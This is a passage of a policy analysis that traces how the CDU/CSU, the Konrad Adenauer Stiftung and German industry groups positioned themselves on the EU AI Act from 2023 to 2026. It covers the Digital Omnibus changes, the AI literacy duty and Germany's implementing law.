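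The group wanted to keep duties on the largest developers so that companies buying their models, including start-ups, could meet their own obligations under the Act. Its July motion asked for these duties to be binding, whereas in November a government led by Social Democrats proposed a code without initial penalties. The centre-right opposition had therefore asked for stricter rules than the government later proposed, contrary to the usual expectation. The motion predates the governments' paper, so it does not show what the group thought of that proposal.

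The KI Bundesverband (German AI Association), which represents more than 400 AI companies, went further than the CDU/CSU. After the June vote, it demanded changes on decisive points and warned against ideologically driven haste (KI Bundesverband, 2023). On 30 November, it called for the law to keep its focus on applications instead of models, which was close to the three governments' position, and complained that negotiators were confusing "models" with "systems" (German AI Association, 2023). The CDU/CSU had similarly complained in July that Parliament's definitions of "foundation model" and "general purpose AI system" were too hard to tell apart.

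The deal then divided the industry. Bernhard Rohleder, managing director of the digital association Bitkom (2023), called it a political success for show at the expense of business and society, and thought it went too far on generative AI. A day later, the KI Bundesverband (German AI Association) welcomed it in *EU AI Act* (2023) as a decisive step towards legal certainty, though much technical work remained. Hübner's view is between the two, but his main worry, the cost to small companies, is much closer to Bitkom's.

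Hübner and the CDU/CSU group also both cite the statistic that about 73% of large language or foundation models come from the United States and 15% from China. Both took it from a feasibility study that an academy attached to the KI Bundesverband had written for the Economics Ministry. Their use of the same German industry research does not establish that they held a common position.

### The votes of 2024

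Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Wedel's *Rechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für KI in der EU* (2024). The EPP, the largest group, had more than 170 members, and only 95 members of Parliament voted against or abstained, so most of the group almost certainly voted in favour. The CDU/CSU group in the Bundestag had no vote on the regulation. The Bundestag had sent the group's motion to the committees in October 2023 after a debate of almost 70 minutes, according to its *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023).

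The adopted text met some of the group's demands. It did not make environmental harm a criterion for high risk, and it left the recommendation systems of large online platforms off the high-risk list, although Parliament had wanted to add them. The group had also opposed large new authorities in Brussels. Parliament had wanted an independent AI Office with its own legal personality (K&L Gates, *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023), but the office became part of the Commission.

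The group lost on other points. The final text kept the copyright duties and the high-risk status of software that targets job advertisements. It still requires smaller developers of general-purpose models to document their models unless they release them openly. The group had wanted to delete the assessment of effects on fundamental rights, but the negotiators only narrowed it, mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Measured against its own demands, the CDU/CSU had reason to call the result an improvement on Parliament's text and to keep asking for changes.

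The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024. The same day, the KI Bundesverband wrote in *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union* (2024) that national implementation and interpretation now mattered all the more, and named the German supervisory structure and the design of the sandboxes as open questions. The CDU/CSU had raised the issue of supervision in its motion, warning that an overly strict reading of the Act or fragmented supervision could put Germany at a disadvantage, as it believed had partly happened with data protection.

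## 2025 and 2026: applying and simplifying the Act

Only a few of the AI Act's duties applied in early 2025. The bans in Article 5 took effect on 2 February, together with Article 4, which required companies to make sure their staff knew enough about AI. The rules for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026 and August 2027. Companies preparing for them still lacked the technical standards that would explain how to comply, and many member states had not yet named a supervisory authority.

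### "Think Digital!" in February 2025

On 19 February 2025, the European offices of KAS and ZVEI held an event on applying the Act, which about 80 people attended. KAS's invitation, *Think Digital!*, called the Act a "legislative milestone" and said the task was now to make it "a European success story" and strengthen Europe's competitiveness.

The first panel discussed how to apply the Act without much bureaucracy while giving companies legal certainty. The speakers were Voss, Martin Ulbrich of the Commission's AI Office, Viktoriia Shportiuk of the medical technology company Siemens Healthineers, and Till Klein of the Applied AI Institute for Europe. Gorawantschy and Lenzner, who wrote KAS's report, summarise the discussion without saying who made which point.

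According to the summary, the guidelines on the Act already ran to around 60 documents, so the AI Office needed to communicate more simply and companies should share what worked for them. Industry wanted flexible rules that would serve mainly as a "safety net", because innovation takes time and companies cannot adapt quickly. The 2021 and 2022 invitations made a similar argument, that lawmakers should regulate only what existing law misses, but here KAS attributes the view to industry. The summary also warns that Europe could become a "digital colony" and calls for more data, a European-owned search engine, better conditions for AI researchers and greater use of public procurement.

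Voss had warned of a "data colony" in 2020, so the phrase may well have come from him, but KAS does not attribute it to him and describes his keynote in a separate paragraph. According to KAS, Voss called Europe's digital sovereignty non-negotiable and wanted European solutions and a digital single market to secure it. He also wanted the EU to re-examine its legislation, consult companies about their compliance problems and balance competitiveness with data protection.

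The second panel compared the EU with other parts of the world. The speakers were Carolina Costa of Red Global Flag, Sue Daley of the British industry association techUK, Philipp Haas of Bosch and Hosuk Lee-Makiyama of the Brussels think tank ECIPE. KAS recorded that the EU was an "outlier" because it had chosen to regulate AI as a whole. Britain was trying to attract investment with an action plan, and India was waiting to see how the technology developed. In the United States, individual states could still regulate AI whatever the Trump administration did. Calling the EU an outlier was broadly right but slightly out of date, since South Korea had passed its own general AI law in December 2024.

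The panel summary also says that large technology companies can clear any regulatory hurdle, while AI regulation heavily impedes agile small and medium-sized companies. It adds that compliance costs more in Europe than in Asia, which could set Europe back in the global race. KAS gives no figures for either comparison.

### Do small companies bear more of the burden?

The claim is plausible for companies that sell high-risk systems, because much of the cost does not depend on company size. The €300,000 that ZVEI cited for a company with 50 employees is €6,000 per employee. For a company with 5,000 employees, the same cost would be €60 per employee.

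The European Commission also wrote that the compliance burden falls disproportionately on small and medium-sized companies and those just above that size, in the explanatory memorandum to its proposal to simplify the Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). It had collected written answers from 106 small and medium-sized companies, but that consultation covered a whole package of digital laws, and companies with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The Commission relied mainly on its own internal analysis and did not carry out a formal impact assessment, saying the changes were technical. The memorandum therefore supports the claim that small companies are worse off, but does not establish by how much.

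Most small companies, however, do not sell high-risk systems. A small hotel with a chatbot on its website mainly has to make sure guests know they are talking to a machine. The Act also gave small providers some relief from the start, such as simpler technical documentation and fines that take their size into account. "Heavily impeded" therefore fits a start-up that sells software for ranking job applicants much better than it fits small companies in general.

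Large technology companies do have more money and lawyers, but the Act also places duties on them that hardly any small company has, especially for the most capable general-purpose models. Some of these duties help smaller companies, such as start-ups that depend on OpenAI's documentation. Lighter rules for everyone could leave smaller companies with less information but the same responsibility to their customers.

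### The Commission's proposal

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. That month KAS was inviting people to an event with the slogan "Cut and Simplify", a change from the "success story" of February. The Commission's reasons for the proposal were mostly practical. Standards, national authorities and the bodies that were supposed to test products were all behind schedule, so under the original dates companies would have had to comply before they could find out how.

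The proposal therefore tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, and set final dates in December 2027 and August 2028. It also extended the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones and gave the AI Office supervision of many systems built on general-purpose models. Providers who had concluded that their system was exempt from the high-risk rules would no longer have had to register it in the EU database. The Commission estimated savings of about €297 million to €433 million for companies, authorities and the public.

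The Commission also wanted to change Article 4 of the 2024 Act, which required every provider and professional user of an AI system to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff. The duty applied regardless of risk, so it covered a tax adviser who drafted letters with a chatbot as well as a hospital that used AI in diagnosis. Under the proposal, companies would no longer have this duty, and the Commission and the member states would have to promote AI literacy instead. Separate training duties for users of high-risk systems would remain.

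### KAS on Article 4

KAS supported this change in a short paper, *AI training requirements should be reformed to be more practical*. The paper is undated, but it discusses the Commission's proposal, and KAS had listed the German version on its website by 3 March 2026, so it must have appeared between late November 2025 and that date. It lists Leonie Mader, the foundation's AI adviser, as the contact but has no named author or outside partner, so it can count as a text by the foundation itself.

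KAS accepts that AI carries risks, including discrimination and disinformation, and that people need to learn how to handle it. But it gives four reasons for opposing a legal duty to train them.

One problem is that it is not yet clear what courses should teach. Many explain technical matters, such as the types of machine learning, which do little to help people understand the risks in a particular workplace. KAS compares this to teaching people to drive without telling them whether the vehicle is an SUV or a Bobby Car, a toy car for toddlers. Both have four wheels and a steering wheel, but knowing that won't prevent many accidents. The risks depend on the context, such as the quality of the data and how much time an employee has to check the results. Most companies are still experimenting with AI, so there are few established routines to teach.

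KAS also thinks that technical and organisational measures work better than instructions. An employer can tell employees not to enter trade secrets into an AI system, but it is safer to choose a model and a storage location from which the data cannot leak.

The paper's third objection is that AI courses are separate from other compulsory training, such as data protection courses, although the two subjects overlap in daily work. KAS would rather build AI skills into each profession's vocational and continuing education. Finally, KAS argues that a legal duty leads companies to buy courses that end in a certificate, because a certificate is easy to show to an inspector. It says people learn more from continuous and often informal training, which is harder to document.

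The criticism of generic courses is convincing, but it applies more to how companies applied Article 4 than to the article itself. The 2024 text required "measures", which need not be courses, and did not require certificates. It also required companies to consider the context in which they would use the system and the people it would affect, which KAS finds missing from the courses. A clearer explanation of the duty might have solved much of the problem. KAS's best reply would probably be that companies facing a vague duty will always buy whatever makes compliance easiest to prove. But KAS offers no data on the courses, so it is hard to tell how common the useless ones are.

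A more serious limit of technical locks, like the barrier at the car park, is that they work only where the employer knows in advance what must not happen, as with trade secrets. A recruiter looking at a ranked list of applicants has to judge whether the ranking is reasonable, and no lock can do that for her. If she doesn't know that ranking software can reproduce past discrimination, she is less likely to notice it. KAS names discrimination as a risk at the start of the paper, but its example of a technical solution deals only with leaks.

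The Commission's proposal would have removed the duty from companies altogether, apart from the special rules for high-risk systems, but KAS describes it as weakening the duty and concludes that lawmakers should accept it. The paper's call for practical, sector-specific learning is as consistent with rewriting the duty as with abolishing it.

KAS mentions resistance in Parliament but does not set out the arguments. The final law shows the case for keeping a duty on companies. In it, Parliament and the Council call AI literacy crucial for informed decisions about using AI. An employer decides which system its staff use and for what, and a ministry can hardly teach them about that particular system. Parliament and the Council nevertheless accepted part of the criticism, writing in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that strict obligations did not suit every type of company and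 added to the burden, particularly on smaller ones.

Under the resulting compromise, companies must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to meet the duty, and both the Commission and the member states must support companies, especially smaller ones, in their efforts. KAS got a weaker duty, but not the version it had asked lawmakers to accept. The examples may help with its complaint that nobody knows what to teach.

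### The Omnibus as adopted

Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, replacing the amendments it had passed in March (European Parliament, 2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June. The regulation, dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline for many high-risk systems.

The legislators dropped the link to standards and set fixed dates:

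| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

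Fixed dates make planning easier, but the original problem will return if the standards are late again. The delay may also have effects well beyond 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), the German version of the text, explains how the Act treats systems already on sale. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the rules start to apply, it may keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A company that launches an applicant-ranking program in 2027 can therefore avoid the new requirements until it significantly changes the program's design. Software changes often, so this exception may be more useful to makers of long-lived machines and devices.

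Other parts of the Act went ahead. From 2 August 2026, providers had to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and make AI-generated content recognisable, subject to the short transition for older systems (Bergt 2026, *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*, taz). The Omnibus also banned AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can also cover general-purpose image generators if they readily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

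As well as extra time, the Omnibus gives all small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, a simplified way to set up their quality management system. The 2024 Act allowed this only for microenterprises, the smallest businesses. The change should reduce the cost that made ZVEI's estimate so high, but the size of the reduction will depend on the Commission's guidelines. The legislators made a smaller concession on registration. Providers who consider their system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, but with less information than before.

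### AI in machines and other products

The Omnibus changed the rules for industrial AI more than the Commission had proposed. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have amended the AI Act and the EU's aviation law. The adopted text also amends the Machinery Regulation and moves machines out of the part of Annex I where the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Machinery law will in future contain the AI requirements for machine builders.

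The Commission must still add rules to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data and logging, and offer a comparable level of protection. These rules are to apply from 2 August 2028. The manufacturer of the press with the hand-detecting component should then have one law to follow instead of two, and the Commission can adapt the human oversight rule, which suited that machine badly. The Commission's drafting will determine whether the data rule is kept in full. If the Commission finishes late, there will be a gap in the protection that the legislators wanted to maintain.

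The legislators chose a more limited solution for medical devices, toys and other products that stay in the same part of Annex I. The AI Act still applies to them alongside the sector law. But by 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify where the sector law already offers equivalent or better protection, and it may then restrict the matching duties under the AI Act. A company like Siemens Healthineers could benefit considerably or hardly at all, depending on which duties the Commission restricts.

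The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether many AI systems in products count as high-risk. A component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so the component that detects hands in the press qualifies. Software that only makes the press run faster or use less energy has no safety function, but it could still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone.

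These changes went in a direction that CDU and EPP politicians had favoured for years. The CDU/CSU group and Voss had both warned against double regulation, but their statements do not prove that they wanted this particular solution for machinery, which a majority in Parliament and the member states also supported.

### The German implementing law

An EU regulation applies directly, but each member state had to name supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025 and set penalties. Germany missed the deadline. The previous government had published a draft law in December 2024, which lapsed when a new Bundestag was elected, and the Merz government put forward its own in September 2025.

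The Bundestag scheduled the debate and vote for 11 June 2026 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The next morning, ntv reported that the law had passed (*Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland*, 2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, cleared it in July. The law took effect on 29 July, almost a year after the EU's deadline.

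The law makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the main market surveillance authority for AI. The agency is also the central contact point and handles complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Monsees and Fuß attribute this choice to a political preference for "innovation-friendly" and lean supervision in *The AI Act in Germany*, an analysis of the bill published by the research institute IEP in June 2026. The government wanted to use an existing authority with technical experience rather than create a new one. The agency was also to advise companies and run a sandbox in which they could test AI systems under supervision.

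The bill would divide supervision among several authorities. The financial regulator BaFin would remain responsible for AI in its sector, and the existing authorities for products such as machines would keep their tasks. An independent chamber inside the Federal Network Agency would oversee particularly sensitive systems, for example in law enforcement, border control and the courts. The federal states would supervise AI that their authorities develop or use, because several of them had objected that federal control would infringe their autonomy.

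Zenner gives the example of SAP selling a recruitment system to Hamburg, which is both a city and a federal state and would therefore supervise its own use of the system. If a private company in Hamburg bought the same system, the Federal Network Agency would be responsible. The two authorities could disagree about what adequate human oversight means. Monsees and Fuß consider the compromise constitutionally sound but see a risk of fragmented supervision. They recommend that a planned coordination centre at the agency publish uniform guidance on interpreting the Act.

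The CDU/CSU group had warned of this kind of fragmentation in 2023, when it was in opposition, but in government it accepted some of it to reach an agreement with the states. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection organisations, still welcomed the law for bringing supervision together at one agency. In a press release carried by Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), it called for capable supervision and a quick start to approving testing bodies. Its members have a commercial interest in those approvals because they would like to do the testing.

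### The European Data Summit and the Bulgaria study

While Parliament and the Council were settling the Omnibus, KAS held its seventh European Data Summit on 14 and 15 April 2026 under the motto "Enforce. Simplify. Build." The AI Act played little part in the summit. *European Data Summit 2026*, a report by Kuzev, KAS's data and competition adviser, and Homolka, does not mention the Act. "Enforce" referred mainly to the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, and the summit paid particular attention to the large cloud providers. An accompanying KAS study proposed ways to bring those providers under the Digital Markets Act.

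Under "Simplify", participants discussed the Digital Omnibus as a reform of data law. The Commission had proposed this reform in the same package as the changes to the AI Act. Some argued for a more flexible definition of personal data so that companies could use more of it, especially for AI. Others feared that this would create new uncertainty and weaken existing standards. Kuzev and Homolka report both views and describe simplification as a balance between regulatory order and the capacity to innovate. Klaus Müller, president of the Federal Network Agency, took part in the summit three months before his agency became responsible for the AI Act, but Kuzev and Homolka do not mention that role.

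On 12 May 2026, KAS's Bulgarian office and the business association BESCO organised a discussion in Sofia based on the office's study "AI Adoption Landscape in the Public and Private Sectors in Bulgaria". The invitation, *Künstliche Intelligenz in Bulgarien*, announced panels on AI regulation in Europe and its practical implementation in Bulgaria. It does not include a KAS position on whether the rules were too strict, too lenient or about right for the country.
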